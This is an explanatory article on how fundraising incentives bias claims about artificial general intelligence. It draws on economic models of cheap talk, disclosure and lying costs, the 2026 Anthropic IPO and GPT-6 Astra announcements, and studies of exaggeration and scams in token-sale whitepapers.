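# How fundraising incentives distort claims about artificial general intelligence

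## What is claimed, who raises money on it, and what counts as distortion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller companies are trying to build it, and some cryptocurrency projects say they are too. The work needs more money than most founders have, so they raise it from other people. How much those people will pay depends a good deal on how capable they think the systems are and how soon they expect AGI. Anyone raising the money therefore has a fundraising incentive, meaning that they gain cash or a higher valuation when others believe their claims about AGI.

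Someone who raises money on claims about artificial general intelligence may still be right. Insiders see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders don't. So the useful question is how much the incentive distorts their claims, and how much a listener should correct for it.

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The rocket company SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Its total later reached $85.7 billion when the banks running the sale took up extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), so Anthropic's record is for initial proceeds. The next largest offering,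 by the chipmaker SK Hynix, raised $26.5 billion. Anthropic's offer price valued the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion, so a shift in opinion that moves the share price by one percent changes that value by about $15 billion. On the first day of trading, the valuation reached $2.01 trillion before noon and closed near $1.75 trillion.

### A target with several definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a five-level scale that starts with systems about as good as an unskilled person, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition, and Microsoft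 and OpenAI reportedly included a profit figure of about $100 billion in their contract's definition, according to The Decoder.

This matters because the definitions pick out different systems. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells much of the hardware for such models, then announced that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists.

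OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work." The company reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to office routine. Whether those scores meet the definition depends on which jobs count, how one weights them, and whether the comparison is with a typical worker or the best one, so people can reach whichever answer they want. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser found the same disagreement among people who have thought about the term for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that a system that has to read the whole internet to learn does not qualify.

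Even one speaker's statements about AGI can change within months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that by August he was calling the term not useful. Windows Central reported that he later told a podcast "we never defined that".

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the vague definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese-language comparison of the companies' definitions, likewise treats announcements of AGI as a way to influence capital markets. The pattern is consistent with a financial motive but doesn't show one. OpenAI wrote its definition in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with no shares to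 sell. Critics have stakes too; Hanna and Bender, for example, wrote a book called *The AI Con*.

Predictions about when AGI will arrive can also refer to different events. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, separates three stages: a capable system exists somewhere, people use it widely, and the economy measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Wording alone can also shift forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor.

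### Present ability, dated forecasts and ultimate purpose

Claims about what a system can do now are the easiest to check. OpenAI told reporters that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and fill in a draft tax return, and anyone with access can test this. But results can depend on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% when OpenAI's own adapter let it keep its hidden reasoning between requests. Both scores are accurate, but 吴 observes that the lower one comes closer to measuring the model by itself, while the higher one measures a whole tuned system.

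Nobody can score a forecast until its date arrives, and then only if the speaker fixed the terms beforehand. When Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon", he gave no date against which to check the claim. Forecasts also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a schedule for the whole industry. An optimistic AGI forecast that attracts money and talent may likewise bring AGI nearer, so a forecast that comes true does not by itself prove that the forecaster judged the evidence well.

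OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and under its charter the mission also counts as fulfilled if the company's work helps others achieve this. It is hard to picture a result that would show an investor, within the life of the investment, that the mission had failed. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a theory on this difficulty of checking claims about AGI. He argues that ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" can attract venture capital for much longer because the promised transformation is too distant and ill-defined for anyone to check in the present. His evidence is a collection of statements by AGI leaders. He does not test whether vague promises raise more money than precise ones, and his premise that AGI lacks technical feasibility now looks less plausible. Vagueness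 can also be honest, as in the OpenAI charter's acknowledgement that the timeline is uncertain.

Speakers move from one kind of claim to another, as Brockman did in his remarks about Astra. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, which is a claim about the present. He also said that people might eventually look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, which is a forecast of other people's opinions. He then left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A headline writer will keep the first statement, and if it later looks wrong, the speaker can point to the others.

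### Four ways to raise the money

How much a loose claim costs the speaker depends on how the money comes in.

| Channel | Who checks the claims | When the money arrives | What happens if a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sale (ICO): the project sells new digital tokens to the public | Often nobody independent; the project describes itself in a whitepaper, normally unaudited | At the sale, usually before a product exists | The token's price falls; buyers often have no claim on the project's assets |
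| Venture round: private investors buy a stake | The investors, who can question staff and try the product | In rounds, often a year or more apart | The next round comes at a lower price, or not at all |
| Public share offering | Auditors, the banks selling the shares, and a regulator that reviews the disclosures | At the offering, in one large payment | The share price falls; investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus, the legally required offer document |
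| Parent company's budget | The parent's own executives | Year by year, or as the laboratory spends | Executives cut the budget or replace the laboratory's head, and outsiders may never learn why |

Token buyers are in the weakest position because they pay before there is anything to inspect. Venture investors are better placed because they can refuse to invest again. But once they own shares, they gain when the next investor pays a higher price, so they have a reason to repeat the founder's claims they once examined. Venture funds also make most of their profit from a few enormous successes. A small chance of AGI may be what they want to buy, and a founder who gives them a sober middle estimate may make the company less attractive to them.

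A public offering brings the strictest checks. Auditors examine revenue and costs but not forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and a regulator that reviews a prospectus is not vouching for the technology. In the other channels too, any checks are mainly on present facts, while forecasts and claims of grand purpose go largely unchecked.

A laboratory inside a large company doesn't sell shares to outside investors, but its head still has to compete with other divisions for chips and staff, and the parent company has to consider its own share price.

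### Bias and random error

Distortion means a systematic gap, in one direction, between what someone claims and what the evidence available to them supports. A forecast's outcome alone does not show whether it was distorted, because someone can read the evidence fairly and still be wrong, or be right about something that nothing known at the time supported.

The phrase "available to them" matters a good deal with AI companies. According to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the claims about Astra. OpenAI said an internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proposed proof, which still awaited independent scrutiny when the society wrote on 10 September. Anyone who judged Brockman's remarks by Astra alone probably had less evidence than he did.

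Errors are systematic when they tend to fall in the same direction. Suppose a milestone turns out to take ten years. Five outsiders had predicted 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years, and five founders had predicted 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Two of the outsiders are off by six years, more than any founder, but the outsiders' errors are random and cancel out, so their average is exactly 10. The founders' average is 6 because their predictions are biased and all fall short. Asking five hundred more founders of the same sort would not bring the average closer to 10, since they would miss on the same side.

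A listener who knows the size of a bias can correct for it. Adding four years to each founder's forecast gives 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, which is much more accurate than the outsiders' forecasts. Discarding the founders' forecasts would have wasted the best information available. But someone has to learn the four-year correction from earlier forecasts whose dates have passed, and the bias has to stay steady from one case to the next.

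### Where a one-sided claim comes from

The plainest source is lying: the speaker says something they believe to be false.

Selective emphasis misleads without a false statement. A company that quotes the 99.9% and leaves out the 62.7% gives a wrong impression of its model. In a related case, Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the one it released.

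People can also persuade themselves. A founder who gives the same confident pitch two hundred times, to listeners who reward confidence, may sincerely come to believe it more firmly than the evidence warrants.

Selection distorts published forecasts even when money hasn't biased anyone's judgment. The five outsiders' forecasts averaged ten years, which was correct. If only the two most optimistic, who said 4 and 7 years, think it worthwhile to start a company, and reporters then interview only company founders, the published average is 5.5 years. That is four and a half years too short, although both founders gave honest estimates. Surveys of AI researchers may suffer from a milder version of this, since people who expect little from a field are less likely to enter it.

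Each of these takes different evidence to establish. Proving a lie requires a record of what the speaker believed at the time, such as internal emails, test logs or sworn testimony. A public claim that turned out to be false is not enough. Showing selective emphasis requires the complete set of results, preferably from tests run by someone else. Sarma and colleagues cite work showing that outside evaluations often give substantially lower scores than developers report. Selective emphasis would produce such a gap, but honest differences in test setup would also account for some of it.

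Self-persuasion and selection are harder to separate, because in both cases private opinions match public ones. Timing helps to tell them apart. Self-persuasion is more likely if a person's forecast timelines grew shorter after they acquired a stake, while those of colleagues who saw the same data but had no stake did not. Selection is more likely if the person was just as optimistic before there was any money to be made. Forecasts from people who tried to raise money and failed would also help, but hardly anyone collects them. A difference of opinion proves nothing by itself, since the RAND team notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

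Anyone designing a remedy has to consider whether a biased forecast comes from lying or from sincere optimism. The threat of a lawsuit may change what a liar says in a prospectus, but it has much less effect on a sincere optimist, who would repeat the same forecast under oath. The distinction might not matter to a listener who only wants a more accurate date, since a four-year bias needs the same correction either way.

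## Why raising money can bend a claim: the economic models

An investor who has learned that founders' forecasts run four years early can add four years. But founders know that investors do this and can shorten their forecasts further to compensate. Economists have modelled this kind of contest since the early 1980s. Their models differ mainly in how much a speaker loses by saying something untrue, which affects how much a listener can still learn.

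### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check when it is made. A podcast remark that AGI is three years away comes close. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Applied to AGI, it has a founder who privately knows how far the company has got, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (finished). The investor knows only that every point on the scale is equally likely. The founder makes a statement, and the investor then picks a valuation on the same scale. The investor wants the valuation to match the truth and loses the square of the difference. The founder wants the valuation to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, b, and loses the square of the distance from that target. Both know b, which is 0.1 in this example.

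Founders can't credibly report exact figures here. If the investor took the figures at face value, a founder whose true figure is 0.5 would say 0.6 and get exactly the valuation they wanted. An investor who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the founder would say 0.7, and so on until the figures clustered at the top of the scale and the investor could learn nothing from them.

Vaguer language can survive. Suppose founders use only two words, "low" when the truth is below some cutoff x and "high" when it is above. An investor who hears "low" picks the middle of the low range, x/2, and one who hears "high" picks (1 + x)/2. A founder exactly at the cutoff has to be indifferent between the words, since otherwise founders just to one side of it would switch. So that founder's target, x + 0.1, must be halfway between the two valuations:

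x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

"Low" therefore produces a valuation of 0.15, and "high" produces 0.65. A founder at 0.29 wants a valuation of 0.39 and says "low", because 0.15 is slightly closer to 0.39 than 0.65 is.

Adding a third word would not work if b is 0.1. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to 1.2 on a scale only 1 wide. Two ranges fit only if 4b is less than 1, so once b reaches 0.25, even "low" and "high" stop working and the founder conveys nothing.

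The investor still learns a good deal from two words. When b is 0.1, the two words remove 63% of the investor's uncertainty, measured as variance. When b is 0.2, the cutoff falls to 0.1 and they remove only 27%. In both cases the investor's valuations are right on average.

The words are not equally informative, though. "High" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so a company a third of the way there uses the same word as one that has nearly finished. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, from a Stanford finance course, that firms in this model give more precise information when they are doing badly. A listener should therefore learn more from an admission that a project has slipped than from an announcement that AGI is close.

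All this depends on the founder not wanting too high a valuation. If a founder wants the highest one available, Smith shows that investors learn nothing from the founder's claims. If two phrases led to different valuations, every founder would use the one that led to the higher valuation, whether or not it was true, and investors would stop responding to it. Investors can learn from a forecast only if something makes the founder care about accuracy as well as valuation.

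Even investors who allow for a founder's exaggeration can fund the wrong companies, because many of their decisions are yes or no. With b at 0.1, an investor who knew the truth would fund every company above 0.5, but founders want the money, and so ask for it, whenever they are above 0.4. The companies that ask average 0.7, so the investor agrees to fund them. As a result, 60% of companies get money instead of 50%. With full information, the investor would have turned down the extra 10%.

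Wolitzky also describes a case in which a self-interested seller can be believed. The seller wants only to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller can then credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a laboratory that always wants more money might still be believable about which of its research lines is going best. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller recommends.

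The model fits AGI imperfectly because its founder knows the truth, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The scale could instead represent the founder's private best estimate, but then even a perfectly honest founder gives the investor only an estimate. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) add in *Bayesian Bullshit* that the standard cheap-talk model contains no liars. A liar knows the truth and tries to conceal it, which requires words with an agreed meaning, but in cheap talk a word means whatever listeners have learned to infer from it. "AGI" already partly works this way because it has several definitions.

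### Facts that a listener can check

Investors learn much more when the speaker can stay silent but can't lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman kept truthful by product demonstrations or advertising laws. Suppose AI companies have private scores on some test, spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they all stay silent, investors assume 50 for each, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and then those above 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

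Milgrom proves the result with averages. A seller can always reveal everything, so none has to accept less than full disclosure would bring. Buyers' estimates must also be right on average, so if some sellers got more than that, others would get less, and those others would reveal everything instead. Buyers bring this about through what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", treating anything withheld as bad.

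A variant in the same article fits AI launches well. The buyer has time for only a few of the seller's results, so the seller shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a laboratory has run 40 comparable benchmarks and announces six, a reader should assume that the other 34 came out no better than the weakest of the six, but can do so only if they know that the laboratory ran 40.

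Unravelling often stops partway. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives several reasons, including that disclosure can be costly, for instance because it helps competitors, and that outsiders may not know whether the firm has any information to disclose. The second reason can keep many bad results hidden. Suppose a quarter of companies have never run the test. Investors can't tell them from companies that ran it and did badly, so every company scoring below 33 can stay silent. The untested companies would average 50 if tested, and the hidden low scorers average about 17. There are equal numbers of each, so investors value a silent company at 33, and a company that scored 30 does better by not disclosing its score.

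Unravelling doesn't apply to forecasts, because the argument requires reports that can't be false, and nobody can check an AGI date in advance. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) opens with a share offering in which a firm presents an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The audited figures are closest to the salesman's verifiable data. The demonstration shows that the system did something at least once, and the forecast is still an opinion after the bankers have reviewed it. A laboratory can publish the test results behind its AGI date, but getting from those results to a date takes judgement. Investors also can't infer much from a company's silence, because the company may not have a date to give.

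### When exaggeration has a price

Lying is possible but costly for most real claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to the cheap-talk model a cost that rises ever faster as the exaggeration grows. The cost might be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

Almost everyone in Kartik's model overstates. Listeners expect this and discount every claim, so a speaker who told the truth would seem worse than they are. Founders who would rather be honest therefore exaggerate too, and suffer the consequences of lying without fooling anyone. Because there is a limit to how much a company can claim, a group of the best companies make the same maximal claims even though they differ in quality. The worse the consequences of lying are for the speaker, the closer claims come to the truth and the fewer speakers make the maximal ones.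 Announcing that AGI is here, or nearly here, is about the largest claim an AI company can make, and if several make it, listeners can't use it to rank them.

In Kartik's model, listeners know how much speakers stand to gain. In practice, outsiders can't always tell whether a founder plans to sell shares next month or won't need money for years. Fischer and Verrecchia modelled this problem in 2000, and *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out their model in full. A manager privately learns roughly what the firm is worth and publishes a figure that may be exaggerated. Larger exaggerations hurt the manager more. Investors know how strong the incentive to exaggerate is on average, but not how strong it is for this manager.

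They respond in two steps. First they subtract the average exaggeration. Then they compare what is left with the value of a typical firm and believe only a fraction of the difference:

fraction believed = V / (V + N + E)

Here V is the variance of firms' true values, N is the variance of the error in the manager's own information, and E is the variance of exaggeration across managers.

Suppose companies are worth $10 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $1 billion. Their founders know the true value exactly, so N is zero, and exaggerate it by $1 billion on average, also with a standard deviation of $1 billion. The fraction believed is then 1/(1 + 0 + 1), or one half. When a founder claims $13 billion, investors subtract the average exaggeration to get $12 billion, which is $2 billion above the average company. They believe half of that difference and pay $11 billion. An honest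 founder with a $12 billion company gets only $10.5 billion, less than the $11 billion paid to a founder who claims $13 billion for a $10 billion company.

If every founder exaggerated by exactly $1 billion, investors would subtract that amount from each claim and recover the true value. So in this model, only variation in the bias harms investors, not its average size.

It also follows that investors learn more when they can see what a speaker stands to gain. Nguyen adds that when investors are unsure of managers' motives, they respond less to reports, so managers gain less from exaggerating and do it less on average. Claims in such a market can therefore be milder yet less informative.

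### Ten honest founders

A forecast can be badly biased even if none of these models applies. Suppose AGI is 15 years away and ten founders each make a sincere, independent estimate. Their estimates are right on average and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years. Investors back the founder with the earliest date because that company appears to offer the quickest return.

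In samples of ten from a normal distribution, the lowest value falls on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The winning forecast therefore averages

15 − 1.54 × 5 ≈ 7.3 years.

That is less than half the true wait, even though nobody lied or was careless. If reporters interview the three most optimistic founders instead of one, the average they publish is about 9.7 years.

More competition makes this worse. The earliest of two estimates averages 12.2 years, and the earliest of a hundred averages 2.5. The effect is milder when founders share information. They read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so they share some of their errors, and only the differences let one founder stand out. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the earliest of ten estimates averages about 9.6 years.

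Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse. Milgrom gives the example of companies bidding for oil drilling rights. Each company has an unbiased estimate of how much oil is underground, but one that overestimates is more likely to win, so on average the winners have overestimated. Bidders can correct for this by bidding less than their estimate. In the example above, someone listening to an AGI founder can correct for it by adding 7.7 years to the founder's date, but only if they know that nine other founders gave later dates.

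### What restrains a founder

Most founders hope to raise money again, so they have a reason to care about their reputation. Suppose an exaggeration would add $20 million to the current round, and exposure before the next round would cost $50 million. Exaggerating pays only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. The chance is likely to be higher than that for a revenue figure that investors will check within a year. For an AGI date ten years off, it is close to zero, because the company will have finished several more rounds before anyone can check the forecast. Repeat fundraising can even add to the pressure to exaggerate, because a company that sold its last round on rapid progress may have to accept a lower price if it makes more cautious claims.

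A project that sells tokens only once has no later funding round to protect. In *Optimal financing with tokens*, Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2021) model developers who have no money of their own and whose effort buyers can't observe. The more cash these developers need, the fewer tokens they keep, and the weaker their reason to finish the product. The model concerns effort rather than exaggeration, but Momtaz's theory of exaggeration in token sales starts from a similar conflict. Gryglewicz and colleagues conclude that token sales particularly suit projects with long development phases, contrary to the usual complaint that these projects sell tokens years before they deliver.

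Legal liability restrains some claims much more than others. Smith observes that investors who sue must prove that they acted on the statement and lost money as a result. An investor who had already discounted the exaggeration was not misled and has a poor case. Many companies also carry insurance against such suits. I expect liability to matter most for statements of fact that investors actually believed, and least for forecasts that everyone discounts.

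A founder's public claim reaches competitors as well as investors. Smith works through a 1994 model by Gigler in which a firm has to raise a fixed sum by selling shares, and a competitor hears what it tells investors. If the firm claims that demand is strong, its share price rises and it can sell a smaller stake, but the competitor also expands and reduces the firm's profits. The firm would always claim strong demand if it spoke privately to investors and weak demand if it spoke privately to the competitor, so neither would believe it. When both hear the same statement, the incentives to overstate and understate demand partly offset each other, and the statement conveys some information.

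Regulators are another such audience. A company that tells investors its models will soon do most human work gives officials a reason to regulate it, and fear of regulation should moderate its claims. But if the company expects the rules to burden smaller rivals more, it might benefit from making alarming statements about its own technology.

Hiring can also both encourage and restrain exaggeration. Researchers who want to work on AGI will prefer a laboratory that seems close to it, so a company has a reason to sound optimistic even when it needs no money. *Deceiving Two Masters*, by Feller and Schäfer, models a related motive, in which managers bias financial reports to look talented to the labor market. If investors are unsure of the manager's incentives, this bias adds noise to the reports and makes them less useful. But a laboratory's staff see its internal results, so they can leave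 if its public claims are plainly false, and they can tell others why.

### The novelty trap

Researchers who depend on grants or corporate money face similar pressure. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) applies Rayner's (2004) idea of the "novelty trap" to AI. Funding is plentiful, but funders expect quick innovation and returns, so researchers have an incentive to exaggerate how fast and how inventive their work is, and to play down doubts about safety and reliability. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure. Thais notes that many leading academics also receive substantial support from technology companies.

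The two parts of this strategy conflict, because a researcher who tells funders that a technology is unlike anything before it also gives the public a reason to ask about unfamiliar dangers.

Thais's examples include the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark, so that it could market the inflated result. Such cases show that exaggeration happens, but not that funding pressure causes it, because there is no comparison group. Thais defines hype as any claim without rigorous empirical or theoretical support. By that standard nearly every AGI forecast is hype, even if it comes true, so the definition is of little use for measuring distortion.

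### Predictions to test

The models lead to different expectations about the record:

- The same speaker should be more optimistic in claims that nobody can soon check than in claims that somebody can. If a founder's one-year forecasts run as early as the ten-year ones, relative to their length, sincere optimism becomes a better explanation than cheap talk.
- Bad news from a company should be more specific than good news, and should predict outcomes better.
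- When a laboratory leaves out a standard benchmark, independent testers should tend to find a worse result there than on the benchmarks it published.
- Exaggeration should be greatest in token whitepapers, smaller in pitches to venture investors and smallest in a prospectus.
- If investors correct for the average bias, exaggerating more than one's competitors may still bring in extra money, but a general rise in exaggeration should not. If it does, investors are more credulous than the models assume.
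- Prices should respond more strongly to a claim when investors can see what the speaker stands to gain.
- If selection is the main cause, the gap between the dates given by founders who raised money and by those who failed to should widen as more founders compete.
- If the novelty trap operates, organisations should say less about the risks of their systems while they are seeking money. Frequent, specific warnings during a fundraising round would count against it.

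## Large-sample studies of token whitepapers and merger projections

Token offerings make exaggeration easy to study because thousands of small projects make similar pitches and the results come in quickly. *Initial Coin Offerings* (Momtaz, 2020) reports that these offerings had raised more than $27 billion by the end of 2019. Most of the projects had nothing to do with AGI, but hardly anyone checked their founders' claims before the money came in, so if fundraising incentives distort claims anywhere, they should do so here.

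### Exaggerated whitepapers

In the most direct test, *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, Momtaz (2021) used language-analysis software to measure exaggeration in the whitepapers of 495 token offerings. Roughly speaking, such software scores a document's wording, so a whitepaper that promises to transform every industry should score higher than one that describes a half-finished prototype. Momtaz then compared how projects with higher and lower scores fared.

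The exaggerators raised significantly more money in less time. Once their tokens began trading, they had lower initial returns and larger early price swings than the others, and their projects were more likely to fail. Momtaz explains this by the small size of each buyer's stake, which gives no single buyer enough reason to investigate a claim. A market price combines what all the buyers know, so exaggeration helps a project until trading starts and then hurts it.

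Momtaz concludes that investors don't see through the exaggeration at first. But the results would look much the same if investors discounted claims correctly on average. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, such investors overpay the worst exaggerators and underpay honest founders, so the exaggerators' prices later fall even though investors as a group haven't overpaid.

The evidence on returns doesn't show that token buyers overpaid overall, so it can't show that exaggeration fooled the whole market. Momtaz's 2020 article reports an average gain of 8.2% on the first day of trading, although about 40% of tokens fell. *ICO investors* (Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli, 2020) covers 306 offerings that had raised at least $1 million each. Nine months later, the average return was still positive, even after subtracting the gains of Bitcoin or Ethereum. Both samples leave out projects whose tokens never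 traded, so they make the market look better than it was. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli also found that the price of Ethereum drove token returns more than anything else, which makes a token's price a noisy measure of whether its founders told the truth.

Ambition could also explain part of the higher failure rate, since an honest founder attempting something very hard will fail more often than one attempting something easy. In his 2020 article, Momtaz used experts' ratings of each project's "vision" and found that projects rated one standard deviation higher were 21.5% more likely to fail. Projects with management one standard deviation better were 19.8% less likely to fail. Buyers seem to have known that more ambitious projects fail more often, since they didn't pay more for vision.

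Even when projects that raise more money later deliver lower returns, exaggeration need not be the cause. In *Financing sustainable entrepreneurship*, Mansouri and Momtaz (2022) scored 1,043 token offerings on how much their whitepapers emphasised environmental, social and governance goals. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 28% more funding, or about $3.4 million, and with returns at least 16% lower, relative to the market, over the first year of trading. They attribute this to some buyers accepting lower returns to support a cause they like. People who want AGI to exist might also accept lower returns.

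The software measures wording, which can mislead in both directions. A language score is likely to flag a project that truthfully calls its system the best in the world at some task, and to pass a fraudulent one that modestly describes a working prototype that doesn't exist. Mansouri and Momtaz could check their method on large public companies, where its scores closely matched those of commercial rating agencies. To check an exaggeration score in the same way, someone would have to compare each whitepaper with the code, staff and customers the project had at the time.

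Other studies of whitepaper language disagree about how much the wording matters. *Positive tone and initial coin offering* reports that tokens with more positive whitepapers had higher first-day returns, whereas Momtaz found lower initial returns for issuers who exaggerated. Both can be right, because a founder with good news will also sound positive. Thewissen, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking the black box of ICO white papers*, sorted the sentences of 5,210 whitepapers into 30 topics. Artificial intelligence and data management was one of the most discussed topics, while legal disclaimers and risks got the least space. The mix of topics helped to predict which projects would raise money but did little to predict how their tokens performed after listing.

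### Descriptions that don't match

Phua, Sang, Wei and Yu looked for token projects that gave different details on different listing websites. Such discrepancies are easier to establish than exaggeration. For example, AdHive's fundraising limit was $17.49 million on one site and $12 million on two others, so at least one figure had to be wrong.

For *Don't trust, verify*, Phua, Sang and colleagues copied the listings from five such websites every month from August 2018 to August 2019. They matched 5,935 offerings across the sites and compared 13 characteristics of each, such as its start date, its country and the currencies it accepted. In 34% of offerings, at least one detail differed between sites when the offering first appeared in the data. The team then took scam allegations from DeadCoins, a website where the public reports failed and fraudulent tokens, and kept those that a regulator,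 the press or an online forum also mentioned, which left 115 scams. About 4% of the offerings with mismatches had such an allegation, compared with 1% of the others.

After statistical controls, offerings with any mismatch had more than three times the risk of a scam allegation. But an offering can only show a mismatch if it appears on at least two sites, and the average offering appeared on 1.9. Heavily advertised offerings therefore had more chances to be inconsistent, and probably more people watching them. When the team adjusted for the number of sites and the quarter of launch, the extra risk per additional mismatch fell from 25.3% to 14.0%. Mismatches in basic facts such as dates and countries predicted scams, but mismatches in details such as the fundraising limit barely did.

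It seems odd that a fraudster would leave such obvious clues. Phua and colleagues argue that the clues save the fraudster time. Careful investors ask questions, take up hours, and then don't invest. Suppose one person in a thousand is gullible and brings the fraudster $500. Pitching to everyone is profitable only if answering each careful person costs less than about 50 cents, since

0.001 × $500 = 0.999 × $0.50 (approximately).

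If deceiving careful people costs more, a fraudster does better by putting them off early, as emails from supposed Nigerian princes do. Records on the Ethereum blockchain are consistent with this. The typical holder of tokens from a mismatched offering had a wallet worth 60% less, held fewer kinds of token and traded less often. Reddit forums about these offerings also contained 47% fewer questions.

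Thomas Bourveau, an accounting researcher at Columbia Business School, discussed an earlier version at a conference. Bourveau (2022), in *Trust But Verify*, objects that there is no direct evidence that the projects gave the sites different information. The sites might have collected it at different times or copied it from a muddled whitepaper. He also doubts that a mix-up over which countries' residents may buy tokens would deter a sophisticated investor, since many whitepapers make "truly egregious claims" about their technology and market.

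Phua and colleagues have evidence that the mismatches were not simply careless. Each additional news article about a US regulator's action lowered the odds of a mismatch in offerings launched the next month by 20.5%. If founders had merely become more careful, existing mismatches should also have become more likely to be corrected, but they did not. Bourveau suggests that the listing sites may have become more careful instead, which could mean that they checked new listings better but left old ones unchanged.

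Mismatches also didn't bring in significantly more money, unlike the exaggeration Momtaz studied. That makes sense if mismatches serve to filter buyers, because a wrong closing date doesn't make a project sound better. The study is good evidence about fraud, but it doesn't measure the overselling of a real product.

The estimate of how many offerings were scams is much less certain than the link with mismatches. The 115 confirmed cases are under 2% of the sample. To estimate how many went undetected, the team used four versions of a statistical model, which differ in how they measure public enthusiasm for cryptocurrency before each launch. These put the share of scams at 38.3%, 38.7%, 28.7% and 20.6%. The standard errors are all below 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of model affects the estimate far more than chance does.

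Assuming that 40% of offerings were scams and that scams raised as much as the average offering, the team estimated potential losses of $12 billion. A later version, *The economics of financial scams* (Phua, Sang and colleagues, 2023), put the share at almost half of 5,873 offerings but the losses at just over $6 billion. The estimated share rose while the estimated losses roughly halved, so neither figure should be treated as a measured rate of fraud.

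### Commitments and code

If wording is a poor guide, buyers can look at what founders have done. Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, collected data on 1,519 offerings. The 551 with public totals had raised $12.9 billion. They checked which issuers had failed by November 2018 and used LinkedIn to count the employees of the rest.

Issuers survived more often and employed more people if they had published a whitepaper, especially one with a budget for the money raised. Earlier venture funding, a founder who had run a company, and vesting also predicted success. Vesting stops insiders from selling their tokens for a set time. Founders who expect to fail lose much more from this than founders who expect to succeed, which is why vesting is an informative signal in signalling theory.

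These are mostly correlations, and a capable founder may both write a proper budget and run the company well. Most of the issuers raised their money in 2017 or early 2018, so Howell and colleagues could follow them for only a year or two. A large staff in late 2018 also doesn't mean the product worked.

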